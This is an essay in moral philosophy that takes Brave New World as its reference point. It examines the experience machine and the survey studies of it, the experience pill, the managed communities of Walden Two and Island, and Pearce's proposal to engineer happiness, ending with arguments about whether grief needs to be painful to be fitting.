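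People might send Boris into the machine for a simpler reason: they know nothing about him except that he enjoyed it. We buy chocolates for people we hardly know without thinking that chocolate is all that matters. Nozick asked instead what we would want for our own children. He described a woman who is proud of her art and her family, and never finds out that the critics snicker at her, her husband has affairs and her children detest her. Few parents would want this life for a daughter, however much she enjoyed it.

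Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers are better than other people at following Nozick's instructions, and found them only slightly more consistent across different versions of the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality misread the story or ignored part of it, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

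In a later study, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked American adults what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on anyone else. This was an improvement because it measured views about benefit, not just what people would do. The machine offered far more enjoyable experiences, including time with enhanced versions of the user's favourite people. Of 140 participants, 42 per cent said they should accept a permanent place. Another 101 read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already gone into their own machines and could no longer be contacted. Of this group, 68 per cent said they should accept.

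Weijers took the difference to show that people matter more than reality. A hedonist can explain it more simply, since life outside would be lonely once everyone had gone, and the machine would supply convincing company. But the hedonist also has to explain why 58 per cent of the first group thought they would be better off turning down a much more enjoyable life. Some may have had irrelevant worries about the machine, as Weijers's students did. Others may have sincerely believed that the more enjoyable life would be worse for them.

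De Brigard (2025) still holds his view in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. He adds aversion to risk as another possible reason for refusing the machine, and points to people who find meaning in the virtual world Second Life. But Second Life's users know that it is virtual, they can log off, and the other people they meet there are real. Nozick himself did not object to using the machine in limited doses.

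### Two lives that feel the same

We can ask people to compare two lives instead of asking whether they would enter the machine, since asking them to choose may distort their answers. Roger Crisp compared two lives that feel exactly alike. One person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and finds love, while the other has all the same experiences in a machine. Nobody has to give up a familiar life, and the machine has already worked perfectly for a lifetime. If the first life still seems better, status quo bias can't be the reason. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, also favours this kind of comparison. He concludes that the thought experiment gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively rule it out.

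In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) asked survey participants about a comparison of this kind, and more than 90 per cent said that a stranger should choose the life in touch with reality. But the survey didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the hedonist's view.

Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, finds a deeper fault in these comparisons, which he calls the Freebie Problem. When two lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one sacrifices no pleasure, so it would be irrational not to choose it. Suppose a woman is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true. Each life contains 100 units of pleasure, and she allows a 5 per cent chance that contact with reality is worth another 10. The real life then has an expected value of 100.5 and the machine life 100, so she will always choose the real one even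 though she is nearly a hedonist.

This is a good explanation of why people would slightly prefer reality, but a poor one of why the deceived artist's life seems so much worse than the life she thinks she has. It implies that she should find the two lives almost equal, but most people don't see them that way.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer hedonists another reply. The real novelist gives other people something to read, while the one in the machine does nothing for anybody, so perhaps we prefer the first life because it is morally better. Similarly, our view of the deceived artist may come partly from our anger at her husband. But nobody wrongs the person in the machine, and the artist's case doesn't ask us to imagine electrodes or a tank. If both lives still seem to lack something, it is harder to explain both reactions by moral anger or by the strangeness of science fiction.

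In 2016 Ben Bramble, a hedonist, questioned whether the machine could do what Nozick promised. He argued that artificial intelligence was too primitive to supply the pleasures of love and friendship, and that a machine which made its users forget how they got there might in effect replace them with someone else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that both objections contradict the thought experiment, which stipulates that the machine works and its user survives. Christopher Belshaw's version of the second objection is harder to dismiss. An ordinary person who suddenly found herself writing as well as Proust would think it odd, and the machine would have to alter her mind a great deal to stop her wondering. It would have to alter her less if she chose a more modest experience.

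Bramble (2016) also gives a positive argument for hedonism in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*. He claims that nothing can benefit or harm us unless it changes what our experiences are like. Otherwise, he says, events after our death could benefit or harm us. But Van Gogh's enormous fame after his death didn't make his life any less unfortunate.

Van Gogh is a good example against the view that fame is part of wellbeing. He is a less useful example against Nozick, who wanted to do things, be a certain sort of person and be in touch with the world. A dead man can't do any of these, so someone who thinks they are good for us can agree that nothing benefits Van Gogh now and still say that it was better for him to paint real sunflowers than to hallucinate painting them.

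The machine may also be a problem for some of hedonism's rivals. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions the usual view that it poses no problem for desire theorists, who can say that it frustrates most people's wants. But the 13 students who accepted Nozick's offer wanted what the machine provides, so a desire theorist seems to have to say that their lives would go well in the tank. This case doesn't require changing anyone's wants first, as the desire machine does.

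### A pill instead of a tank

In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared Nozick's machine with an experience pill. The pill makes its user feel wonderful, but she goes on living in the real world, among the same people, and sees what is in front of her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29 per cent of participants accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. (Hindriks and Douven also offered a pill that improves a person's overall functioning, but one could want that for many reasons besides pleasure.)

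The experience pill is the closest thing in these experiments to soma. When an official on the Reservation bores Lenina, she swallows half a gramme and sits serenely with her eyes on his face, so she remains in the real world. The resemblance holds only for small doses. After her day among the Indians, she takes six half-gramme tablets and is unaware of her surroundings for at least eighteen hours. Linda spends most of her last weeks in the same condition. Nozick mentions that some people regard psychoactive drugs as "mere local experience machines", and soma at Lenina's larger dose would fit that description.

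Hindriks and Douven changed two things at once when they replaced the tank with a pill. A pill is more familiar, and it also leaves the user in contact with reality. The extra 24 percentage points therefore don't show how much people object to losing the real world. Researchers would need two further cases to separate the two effects.

| | The user lives in a simulation | The user lives in the real world |
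|---|---|---|
| Tank or electrodes | Nozick's machine: 29% accept | An electrode that only lifts mood |
| Pill | A pill that brings on a lifelong dream | The experience pill: 53% accept |

If many people accepted the electrode and few accepted the dream, their concern would be reality, whereas the opposite result would mean they objected mainly to the equipment. The results so far suggest only that some people who refuse the machine don't object to artificial happiness itself.

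The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the pill and the machine shouldn't be compared, because the machine offers a choice between pleasure and reality, while the pill offers a choice between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation. This is a fair objection to using the pill to test Nozick's argument. But the difference also makes the pill more useful for thinking about soma, which mostly takes away an evening's boredom or misery that Lenina had some reason to feel.

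The 53 per cent are not necessarily hedonists, because people may choose something for many reasons. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people answer experience machine questions by calculating pay-offs and trade-offs, not by judging what is valuable. A man with chronic depression might take the pill and still think that knowledge and friendship are good for him in themselves. An objective list theorist who counts pleasure as one good among several has good reason to accept a pill that adds pleasure and takes nothing else away.

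The 47 per cent who refused are harder to understand. Some probably worried about addiction or side effects, despite what the story told them. A hedonist might also refuse if the pill's one steady feeling crowded out other pleasures. Bramble thinks that diversity in one's pleasures is important, and the machine's library would offer much more of it than a daily pill. But some may have thought that their feelings ought to have something to do with what was happening around them. Nozick agreed, writing in 1989 that we want our important emotions to fit the facts.

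In the Park Lane Hospital, John sits in tears beside his mother, Linda, while she dies. If he had swallowed a gramme of soma beforehand, he would still have known that his mother was dying, but he would have felt fine. A hedonist has to say that, other things being equal, the soma would have been good for him. Many people who have no objection to Lenina's half gramme during the boring speech would find that hard to accept.

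## Walden Two and Island, planned communities without castes

Someone who takes an experience pill chooses her own contentment, but a community that wants contented adults has to start shaping them as children, before they can agree to it. B. F. Skinner, in *Walden Two* (1948), and Huxley, in his last novel, *Island* (1962), wrote approvingly about communities that do this. Both communities use science to make people happy, but neither has castes or stunted embryos, and their managers are kind and fairly open about what they do.

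### Life in Walden Two

Skinner was an American psychologist who held that people's surroundings determine what they do, chiefly by rewarding some actions. In his novel *Walden Two*, Burris, a psychology professor, and Castle, a sceptical philosopher, visit a rural community of about a thousand people. Its founder, T. E. Frazier, shows them round.

Members of Walden Two earn labour credits instead of wages. Each owes the community 1,200 a year, or about four per working day. An hour's work ordinarily earns one credit, and the managers raise the rate for jobs that nobody wants. If cleaning sewers earns 1.5 credits an hour, the cleaner finishes after two hours and forty minutes, while someone in a pleasant job at 0.8 works for five hours. The credits address a problem that Mustapha Mond thought only Epsilons could solve. Mond's Alphas in Cyprus fought a civil war over who got the menial jobs,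 but nobody had offered them shorter hours for those jobs. Skinner's members also work a four-hour day, which Mond said had made the Irish restless.

Skinner made up his results, just as Huxley made up those of the Cyprus and Ireland experiments. But some of Skinner's readers founded communities to try his system. *Living Walden Two*, a history of these communities, has two chapters on labour credits and one on why people leave. The best-known community, Twin Oaks in Virginia, began in 1967 and has used labour credits for decades. Its members share the chores without a servant class, though their working week, including housework, is closer to forty hours than to Skinner's twenty-four.

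Six Planners, usually three men and three women, make policy, supervise the managers and settle disputes. They serve for up to ten years. When one leaves, the others choose a successor from two people nominated by the managers, and the members don't vote. Frazier objects to elections. In a passage reprinted in Education Week's *Walden Two* (1990), he says that democracy is the will of the majority, not of the people, and that his heart goes out to "the everlasting minority".

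Members of Walden Two can find out a good deal about how the community works. Anyone may look at the evidence behind a rule in its code of conduct, argue against the rule to the managers, and appeal to the Planners. But the code forbids members to argue about it with one another, so a dissatisfied member could learn why a rule existed without learning that many others disliked it too. Frazier says most members don't want to take part in government. Like Mond, he discourages any serious interest in history.

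### Lollipops and soup

The way Walden Two trains its children upsets Castle most. Frazier finishes their ethical training by age six, and he never punishes them. He thinks people who have been rewarded for behaving well keep wanting to behave well, and feel free when they do.

At three or four, each child gets a lollipop dusted with powdered sugar, so a single lick will show. The child may eat it later in the day if it is still unlicked. The teachers ask the children to notice how they feel while they look at the lollipops. Then they hide the lollipops, start a game, and ask what difference that made. When the teachers repeat the lesson a day or so later, the children run to put the lollipops in their lockers. In a more advanced lesson, the children wear the lollipops round their necks for a few hours.

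In another lesson, the children come home tired and hungry from a long walk and have to stand for five minutes in front of steaming bowls of soup. At first they pass the time with jokes and songs, but later the teachers forbid both. Later still, a coin toss decides which half of the children can sit down to eat while the others stand for five more minutes. Frazier says that if the losers resent anything, they resent the coin and not the winners.

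Castle calls this "sadistic tyranny". Frazier replies that these small miseries are much milder than the ones they protect children from. In the World State, nurses let Delta babies crawl towards books and flowers, then terrify them with sirens and electric shocks so that they will hate both for life. Frazier's children take electric shocks too, but in gradually increasing doses to build up their tolerance. That is also unpleasant, but the Deltas lose the chance to enjoy reading, while Frazier's children learn to wait for their supper, which will be useful whatever they decide to do later.

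The lessons may not work. Burris suspects that Frazier is "working on faith" and hasn't tried most of them out, because ten years isn't long enough to test them.

Frazier's training may also make some literature harder to appreciate, a drawback he doesn't mention. When Castle asks Mrs Nash, who looks after the small children, whether those who miss a picnic get jealous, she doesn't understand the question. Frazier takes her puzzlement as proof that the children are seldom envious, and hurries his guests away before anyone can explain it to her. Mrs Nash was twelve when the community began, and he thinks she could probably remember being jealous. People born there might have no such memory. They could find *Othello*, a play about jealousy, as odd as Helmholtz found Juliet's mother. Nobody in Walden Two bans Shakespeare, but a community that got rid of jealousy might still lose the ability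 to appreciate some of his plays. Mond would say this supports his argument. Frazier could reply that never behaving like Othello matters more than enjoying the play, and many people who suffer from jealousy would agree with him.

### "Planned it that way"

The American critic Joseph Wood Krutch attacked *Walden Two* in *The Measure of Man* (1953), calling Skinner's community an ignoble utopia. He objected that Frazier's methods would work equally well for someone with worse aims, and asked what would entitle anybody to choose everyone else's values. He also believed that people have some power to think and choose for themselves that conditioning can't explain. This belief slightly weakens his objection about misuse, since the more of this power people have, the less they need to fear a planner with bad aims. But Krutch could reply that people have enough of this power to be wronged by conditioning,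 though not enough to resist it.

Frazier doesn't inspire confidence. Time's *Skinner's Utopia* (1971) opens with a speech in which he admits that he has had only one idea in his life, to have his own way. When his early experiments went wrong, he wanted to shout at his subjects to behave as they ought.

Skinner answered his critics on 4 September 1956, in a debate with the psychotherapist Carl Rogers at a meeting of the American Psychological Association in Chicago. *Science* published the debate that November as Rogers and Skinner's *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (1956). Skinner said that his critics' only objection to a society with short working hours, flourishing arts and good company was that someone had "planned it that way". He said they would have recommended the same society to everybody if they had found it in a remote corner of the world, where it had grown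 up by itself.

If the people in the remote corner have good lives, it is hard to see why the same lives would be worse in Walden Two. Readers who still prefer the unplanned society must be objecting to something other than how well people live in Walden Two. They may have good reason to, though, because the two societies differ in more than their history. Walden Two has Planners who can change the children's lessons next week, and nobody in the unplanned society has that power.

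Dooley, in *Kuhn and Psychology*, describes the more general argument Skinner made in Chicago. People usually condemn coercion and compulsion but permit inducement and persuasion. Skinner thought all four were techniques of control. In his view, people tolerate the last two only because they are weaker or harder to notice, which preserves an illusion of choice. He argued that since people control one another all the time, the only real decision is whether to do it well or carelessly.

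Rogers replied that a science of behaviour can compare methods of control but can't show that anyone should be controlling people, just as a science can find the best way to build a bridge, but somebody has to want the bridge first. He also drew on his work as a therapist. When therapists tried to direct their clients, he said, the clients became submissive and rigid, and when therapists refused to, the clients became more open and creative. Skinner doubted that refusing made the clients free. He thought control had passed from the therapist to other forces in the clients' lives.

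If Rogers was right about his clients, Walden Two wouldn't work, because its members would become docile and dull. But that is a prediction about what management does to people, and it doesn't explain what would be wrong with management that succeeded.

Dooley concludes that the two men talked past each other, because Skinner started from what an observer can describe and Rogers from what it is like to choose. That seems right about free will, but Skinner's argument has a gap whether or not we have free will. He needed to show that somebody always controls us, and he showed at most that our actions always have causes. Suppose snow delays supper and the children learn to be patient. The delay has caused their patience, just as a Planner would have by keeping them standing in front of the soup. Unlike the snow, though, a Planner can watch the children and try something stronger the next week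 if they grumble.

He could reply that real children face more than snow. Parents, teachers, priests and advertisers all work on them deliberately, and often badly. Frazier makes this point when he says that society attacks the individual while he is still helpless, and has planned its campaigns poorly. But these people disagree with one another. A girl whose church disapproves of dancing may have an aunt who takes her to dances, and she can use what she hears from one to judge the other. In Walden Two, Frazier and a fellow Planner designed the whole course of training. Deliberate upbringing by many people who disagree is therefore a third possibility, besides good control and careless control. It can go badly too, and having many people around doesn't help a child if they all neglect her.

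### John's missing alternative

In his 1946 foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley wrote that the novel's most serious defect was that John can choose only between an insane life in Utopia and a primitive one in an Indian village, which Huxley considered in some ways hardly less odd. If he were rewriting the book, he would add a community of exiles from the World State, living on the Reservation. Its economy would be decentralised and follow Henry George, who wanted to tax the value of land, and its politics would be cooperative, as the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin proposed. John would get to know these people before he went to London.

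Huxley gave the exiles' community different aims from the World State's. He described its philosophy as a "Higher Utilitarianism", which would put happiness second to what he called man's Final End, a mystical knowledge of God or ultimate reality. So if we prefer the exiles' community to the World State, we can't be sure whether we prefer its freedom or its aims.

The foreword also lists four things a dictator would need to make people love their servitude: better techniques of suggestion, a science of human differences for putting people in the right jobs, a less harmful substitute for alcohol and narcotics, and a system of eugenics. Sixteen years later Huxley gave some version of all four to Pala, the happy country in *Island*. NYU's entry on the novel mentions its hypnosis and eugenics. It also quotes the book jacket, which describes children carefully conditioned from infancy, jobs that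 suit people's "physique and temperament", and the moksha-medicine, a drug that deepens awareness.

Newman (1992), in *Brave new world revisited revisited*, argues that Huxley at first overlooked the good that behaviourism could do, but later hoped that behavioural science, together with spiritual enlightenment, might save people from the World State. In 1958 Huxley described Walden Two favourably, as a community so well organised that its members did what they ought to do without coercion.

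### Pavlov for a good purpose

*Island* begins when Will Farnaby, a cynical journalist who works for an oil baron, wrecks his boat on Pala, an island near Sumatra that keeps foreigners out. A Scottish surgeon and a Buddhist king reformed Pala in the nineteenth century. Farnaby hopes to get its oil, but his hosts show him how they live, and he comes to admire them.

Farnaby watches a mother conditioning her baby. While she feeds him, she strokes him, brings him into contact with another person or an animal, such as a parrot, and says "good". The baby comes to associate them with milk and affection. Farnaby remarks that this is pure Pavlov, referring to the Russian physiologist who taught dogs to salivate at a signal. His hosts agree, and say that they use Pavlov's method to teach friendliness and trust, while people elsewhere use it to sell cigarettes, vodka and patriotism.

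Pala also treats children who are likely to become bullies. Doctors examine every child between the ages of four and five with blood tests, psychological tests and an X-ray of the wrist, looking for two types. "Peter Pans" mature late, can't cope with school and become resentful. Pala's chief example is Hitler. These children take capsules that help them grow up normally. "Muscle Men" enjoy pushing people around, as Stalin did. Their teachers direct their energy into chopping wood and climbing rocks, and train them to be more aware of other people's feelings.

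Dr Robert MacPhail, a descendant of the surgeon, claims the tests find every Peter Pan, but he doesn't say how many other children they pick out. Suppose that ten children in a thousand would otherwise grow up to be tyrants, and that the tests find all ten but also pick out 5 per cent of the rest. About fifty harmless children would then be treated along with the ten. This hardly matters if the treatment is an afternoon's climbing, but it matters more if a five-year-old has to take pills because his wrist resembles Hitler's.

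The Palanese also teach children how suggestion works. Schools identify the most suggestible pupils and train them so that demagogues can't use them. The scarecrows in the fields are puppets of a Buddha and of God the Father, and children work the strings. A former king had the idea for the puppets, which are meant to show children that people make their own gods and give those gods the power to pull people's strings in return.

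Huxley knew that such lessons could be unpopular. He had written about the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which from 1937 until 1941 taught Americans to recognise propaganda. Some teachers feared that its lessons would make adolescents cynical, and some army officers feared that recruits would start analysing what their sergeants said.

### Two drugs and two deathbeds

In a 2007 paper on the two novels, Schermer argued that ethicists who discuss mood-altering drugs have mostly taken the dystopian view associated with soma, and that *Island* shows a more hopeful view is possible. Palanese teenagers first take the moksha-medicine, which Dr Robert calls "the reality revealer", as part of their initiation, after a dangerous climb to a temple. When Farnaby tries the drug at the end of the novel, he feels at one with everything, then watches a praying mantis eat her mate and feels a horror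 that soma would have prevented.

It is harder to say whether the moksha-medicine shows people anything true. Feeling at one with the universe is not evidence of being at one with it. Murugan, the young heir to the throne, thinks the drug only produces illusions. Part of Dr Robert's answer is that the experience can transform a person's life even if it refers to nothing outside the skull. Perhaps it can, but he is defending the drug by its effects, as Mond defends soma.

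We can avoid this dispute by comparing how people in the two novels face death, which nobody doubts is real. In Brave New World, Linda dies drugged with soma and barely recognises her son. In Island, Dr Robert's wife, Lakshmi, dies of cancer with her family around her, and her daughter-in-law talks to her so that she stays aware of what is happening. Dr Robert is sad, and has reason to be. Most readers will think that Pala manages death better, but the moksha-medicine has little to do with that. Lakshmi's family helps her mainly by staying with her and telling her the truth.

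Huxley objected to the use of soma as an instrument of government, not to the drug itself. In a shorter piece, *Brave New World Revisited, An Essay*, he wrote that a harmless drug of this sort might be a major blessing, and that kind behaviour has good results even when a pill produces it. He said the World State's tyrants were benevolent, "but they were still tyrants".

In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) explained why he feared tyrants of this sort more than Orwell's. He agreed with Skinner that punishment stops bad behaviour only for a time, and that rewards control people better. Skinner welcomed this because it meant that society could be gentler, but Huxley took it as a warning because people don't resist something they enjoy the way they resist a whip. He thought that a dictator could get people to take a drug like soma without force, simply by putting it on sale. American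 doctors were already writing forty-eight million prescriptions a year for tranquillisers.

Enjoying something doesn't make someone its victim, though. The Palanese also enjoy their upbringing, and so do the members of Walden Two. If we think that Mond manipulates his citizens but Pala's teachers don't manipulate their students, we need to identify a difference other than how pleasant life is in each society.

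### Openness, exit and new managers

| | World State | Walden Two | Pala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the methods | Students tour the Hatchery | Members may inspect the evidence for each rule | Schools teach how suggestion works |
| Knowledge of other ways to live | Controllers lock up the old books | Members learn about the world outside | Some students go abroad |
| Leaving | Controllers decide who goes | Members may go when they like | Children may move to other families |
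| Replacing the managers | Citizens have no say | Planners choose their successors | Representatives govern under a hereditary king |
| Drug | Soma, every day | None | Moksha-medicine, on special occasions |

The World State is open about its methods. The Director of the Hatchery explains them to students, and Henry Foster tells Lenina that conditioning would have made her just as glad to be an Epsilon. Neither of them is disturbed by this. But the Controllers hide any evidence that people have lived differently and liked it. Learning how their wants were produced does people little good if they have nothing to compare those wants with.

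People who know how they were trained and have seen how others live can judge their own upbringing. A Palanese girl who learns at twelve why she likes parrots will probably go on liking them. A Beta who learned why she was glad not to be a Gamma, and then spent a year in a country without castes, might well decide that someone had tricked her. The explanation has to come after the training, since nobody can explain conditioning to a nursing baby. But having to explain it later gives the managers a reason to train children only in ways they will still accept once they understand them.

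The right to leave protects people from managers who are wrong about what makes them happy. It also provides evidence of whether they are happy. Members of Twin Oaks who stay for twenty years when they could have left probably like it, and those who leave can say what was wrong. Mond gets no such evidence because he decides who leaves, exiling Bernard, who begs to stay, and refusing John's request to go.

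The value of the right to leave depends on what people could take with them and where they could go. Labour credits buy nothing outside Walden Two. A forty-year-old who had never earned a wage or rented a room might find the outside world frightening, even if Frazier was happy to let her go. And she can leave only because Walden Two is a small place in a large country that Frazier doesn't run. If one Board of Planners ran a thousand identical communities covering the whole earth, people could leave one community only for another just like it, under the same Board.

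Neither author does as well on replacing the managers. Skinner denied that Walden Two was a dictatorship. Segal (1987), in *Walden Two: The Morality of Anarchy*, quotes his claim that it was anarchistic because members praised and criticised one another face to face, and so did for themselves what authorities do elsewhere. This may describe daily life there, but Walden Two still has Planners. Frazier defends them by saying that they have no police and would lose their power if they made people less happy. For that to work, members would have to notice that they were less happy and find out that others had noticed too. But the Planners design the training that shapes what members notice, and the code stops members from comparing complaints about it.

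Pala's weakness is its monarchy. Murugan has grown up abroad, wants motorbikes and oil money, and despises everything that Dr Robert has shown Farnaby. When he comes to the throne, he invites in the dictator of a neighbouring country, whose soldiers shoot Dr Robert. Huxley wrote this ending to show that a sane society couldn't defend itself against insane neighbours. It also shows that the Palanese had made no arrangement for removing a bad king, although they had trained every child not to be a tyrant.

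### What remains against a kind manager

Suppose Walden Two were changed to fix these problems. Its members would learn how the lessons worked and how other people lived. They could discuss the code with anyone, vote the Planners out every four years, and leave with enough money to start again. The lessons would leave their abilities intact, and nearly everyone would be happy. Would there still be anything to object to?

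Many political philosophers would say that letting the members dismiss the Planners would remove the worst of the problem. Philip Pettit holds that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could interfere at will. This explains what is wrong with Mond's rule and Frazier's even when they do only good, but it is no objection to Planners whom the members can dismiss.

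The strongest remaining complaint is about how a manager of behaviour sees the people he manages. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished between treating someone as a person one can argue with or resent and treating him as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Frazier treats Castle in the second way. When Castle says that the lollipop lesson revolts him, Frazier answers that he wouldn't want to deny him an emotion he seems to enjoy. A Planner who habitually thought like this would take every complaint as a sign that a lesson had failed, and would improve the lesson without asking whether the complaint was true. Members might be perfectly content with the result. Time quotes the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr as saying that man's dignity comes chiefly from his freedom and his "capacity for self-determination". People who share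 that view will think that contented members have lost something important if nobody takes their objections seriously.

The best reply is that you can manage people and still reason with them. After insulting Castle, Frazier gives him reasons for the lessons, some of them good. Good parents do both, and so do governments. Since 2012 British employers have had to enrol most of their workers in a pension automatically, because officials knew that people tend to stay with whatever they have. The government was open about this, anyone may opt out, and about nine in ten workers stay in. Hardly any of them feel they are being treated like laboratory animals, and they will be better off when they retire.

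A pension is one decision, while Frazier's lessons shape a child's whole character before the age of six, so people who accept the first may reasonably object to the second. But somebody shapes every child's character, and a hedonist can fairly ask why it should be worse if people who know what they are doing shape a happy one. An objective list theorist could answer that governing oneself is good for a person, and that a member who leaves everything to the Planners misses some of that good. That is probably true, though plenty of people in democracies never vote or go to a meeting, and we don't usually think their lives are going badly for that reason. We would worry much more if the law forbade them to discuss politics with their neighbours. Castle raises the same objection to Frazier's code, and Frazier could answer it by repealing one rule, without making anybody less content.

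## Genetic and chemical happiness chosen by individuals

Frazier needs Planners because he makes people happy by controlling what happens to them. The British philosopher David Pearce would change people's biology instead, so that they could be happy without anyone managing them. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) predicted that drugs and then genetic engineering would abolish suffering over the next thousand years or so. Pearce calls this paradise engineering. It requires no castes or banned books, and adults could choose whether to use it.

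Pearce starts from what psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. People who win a lottery or get married feel wonderful for a while, then drift back towards their usual mood. He blames feedback mechanisms in the brain, which evolved because discontent often helps an animal pass on its genes. If he is right, better governments and marriages can't make people lastingly happy unless somebody also changes their brains.

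### What Pearce thinks Huxley got wrong

In an essay on *Brave New World*, Pearce complains that people judge every society that uses drugs for happiness by one poor fictional example. Soma is a crude drug that pacifies people, but he expects later drugs to deepen people's feelings and make the world seem more vivid. His best real example is iproniazid, which doctors gave to tuberculosis patients at an American sanatorium in the early 1950s. After a few weeks, many patients were exceptionally happy, and their doctors described them as "dancing in the aisles". According to Pearce, most had been crotchety rather than depressed, they were happier than recovery alone would explain, and the effect didn't wear off as it does with recreational drugs. This is an anecdote about one group of patients, so we can't infer from it how healthy people would fare after forty years on such a drug. But it suggests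 that a drug can raise people's spirits without stupefying them.

Pearce also denies that the World State is happy. The Controllers breed people for their jobs but have never bred them to be happy, so they have to keep handing out a drug. If that is right, disliking the World State is weak evidence against a society whose members wake up happy every morning.

The World State barely changes, and Mond would say that contentment requires this. Pearce blames the regime instead. Mond bans a masterly biology paper, and Pearce thinks one could read the novel as a warning about what happens when rulers suppress science. He expects happy people to be more curious and energetic. Raising the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, makes animals keener to act and interested in more things. Rats and monkeys on antidepressants like Prozac tend to rise in social rank, so he argues that happy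 citizens would be harder to push around than unhappy ones.

Pearce admits that humans aren't rats and that good studies of humans were lacking. His own account of mania, the natural state closest to what he has in mind, raises a worse problem. Pearce says people in a euphoric mania are full of energy and ideas, but may also spend recklessly and suffer from delusions. Everything feels so right to them that they can hardly see why anybody would think something was wrong. A whole society in that condition would start many projects and be slow to notice which were failing. Pearce hopes genetic engineers will learn to combine the energy with serenity.

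Pearce rejects Mond's claim that only unhappy people can write tragedies. He also suspects that our descendants will lose interest in tragedies, because they will share so few of the feelings in them, and that their own art would seem vapid to us. *Othello* would be freely available, but few people would read it. Pearce thinks we are too unhappy to judge the art of the future fairly. If so, we are also too unhappy to know that it will be any good. In *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, a reply to Pearce's essay, McCormick asks how Pearce rose above his own darkened mind.

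### Moods that still rise and fall

A rat that can stimulate its brain's pleasure centres by pressing a lever will press for days and ignore food, sleep and sex. Pearce would let people in the distant future live like this if they wanted to, but he doesn't recommend it. He proposes "information-sensitive gradients of bliss", in which a person would always feel well, but good news would still make her feel better and bad news worse.

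Suppose people's moods now range from −5 to +5, where 0 is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and a genetic change raises every mood by 10.

| Event | Mood now | Mood after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Her wedding | +5 | +15 |
| Passing an exam | +2 | +12 |
| An ordinary Tuesday | 0 | +10 |
| Failing an exam | −2 | +8 |
| Her mother's death | −5 | +5 |

The change keeps the events in the same order and the same distance apart. In both columns, passing the exam feels four points better than failing it, so if people act on differences between moods, she has as much reason to study as before. But people might act on proportions instead, and then four points may matter less to someone who already feels splendid, just as a candle makes less difference in a sunny room than in a dark one. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether people act on differences or proportions, and Pearce's hopes for an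 energetic society depend on the answer.

The change also removes all feelings below zero. Merely relabelling the scale, as when we convert Celsius to Kelvin, would make nobody feel better. But painful feelings are sometimes useful. Researchers in London reported in 2019 on Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher with a rare mutation who feels hardly any pain or anxiety. She is cheerful and has had a full life, but she has burned herself on the oven and noticed only when she smelled burning. Pearce accepts that future people will need a substitute for pain to warn them of injuries.

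The last row of the table is the most troubling, because the day after her mother's death, this woman would feel as good as people now feel at their weddings. Pearce's engineers could make an exception for grief and leave it at −5. But then she would fall fifteen points from an ordinary Tuesday, compared with five for people today, and grief might be much harder to bear than it is now.

### Sadness at sad things

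The fullest argument for leaving such feelings alone is in *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics. Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher, chaired the Council, which advised President George W. Bush. In the chapter "Happy Souls", the Council argues that we don't want pleasures detached from what we do, such as the pleasure of playing baseball without playing it. It also argues that healthy feelings fit what has happened to us and move us to do something about it. Shame at lying to a friend is painful, but it shows that we know we did wrong and pushes us to do better. A drug that made us pleased with ourselves whatever we did, like the Council's example of soma, would prevent us from recognizing the wrong and from trying to do better.

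Nozick had already said that we want to do things as well as experience them. The Council adds a point about people who stay in the real world but whose feelings no longer respond to what happens in it. Suppose a man at a party takes Ecstasy and asks a stranger to marry him. He means it, in that he feels just as he would if he were in love. But she would be foolish to accept, because the drug gave him the feeling and he knows nothing about her.

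We can compare him with Sally, a patient of the psychiatrist Peter Kramer. She was painfully shy, an uncle had sexually abused her, and at forty-one she was desperate. On Prozac she negotiated a promotion after eighteen years in the same job, began going out with men, and married one of them. The Council accepts that Sally's new husband and better job make her happy, and that the drug only enabled her to get them. It still wonders whether her husband would love her if she stopped taking Prozac, but one could also ask whether anyone's spouse would still love them if they lost their good health. The Council does not object to chemicals as such. It calls the new drugs a great boon to people with severe depression, because they can help these people feel joy at joyful events and sadness at sad ones.

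By this standard, Pearce's happy people are more like Sally than like the man at the party. They love particular people for reasons, and they feel worse when things go badly. The argument against soma therefore applies to them much less than to Lenina, and only in the case of grief.

The Council's example of fitting grief is St Augustine, who closed his dead mother's eyes and struggled not to weep. He also grieved over his own grief, because he thought he was too attached to earthly things. The Council writes that "nothing hurts only if nothing matters." It thinks that if we suffer less than we should, as Augustine might have if his doctor had given him something to brighten his mood, we risk giving the dead less significance than they deserve.

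That isn't quite true of the woman in the table. Her mother's death has halved her usual happiness. She cancels her plans, rereads her mother's letters and talks about her mother all evening. The death plainly matters to her, although it doesn't hurt. Kass and his colleagues could answer that a ruined holiday might also lower her mood by five points, and that grief is more than a larger drop in mood. She finds the loss quite bearable, and part of grieving is finding it hard to bear.

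Some people are already a little like her. Pearce mentions "hyperthymic" people, who are unusually cheerful without being manic. A hyperthymic woman's moods might run from −1 to +9. If she is laughing again two weeks after her mother's funeral, her friends may be surprised, but those who know her won't usually conclude that she didn't love her mother. So grief can probably be fitting with much less pain than Augustine felt, though it is harder to believe that it could be fitting with no pain at all.

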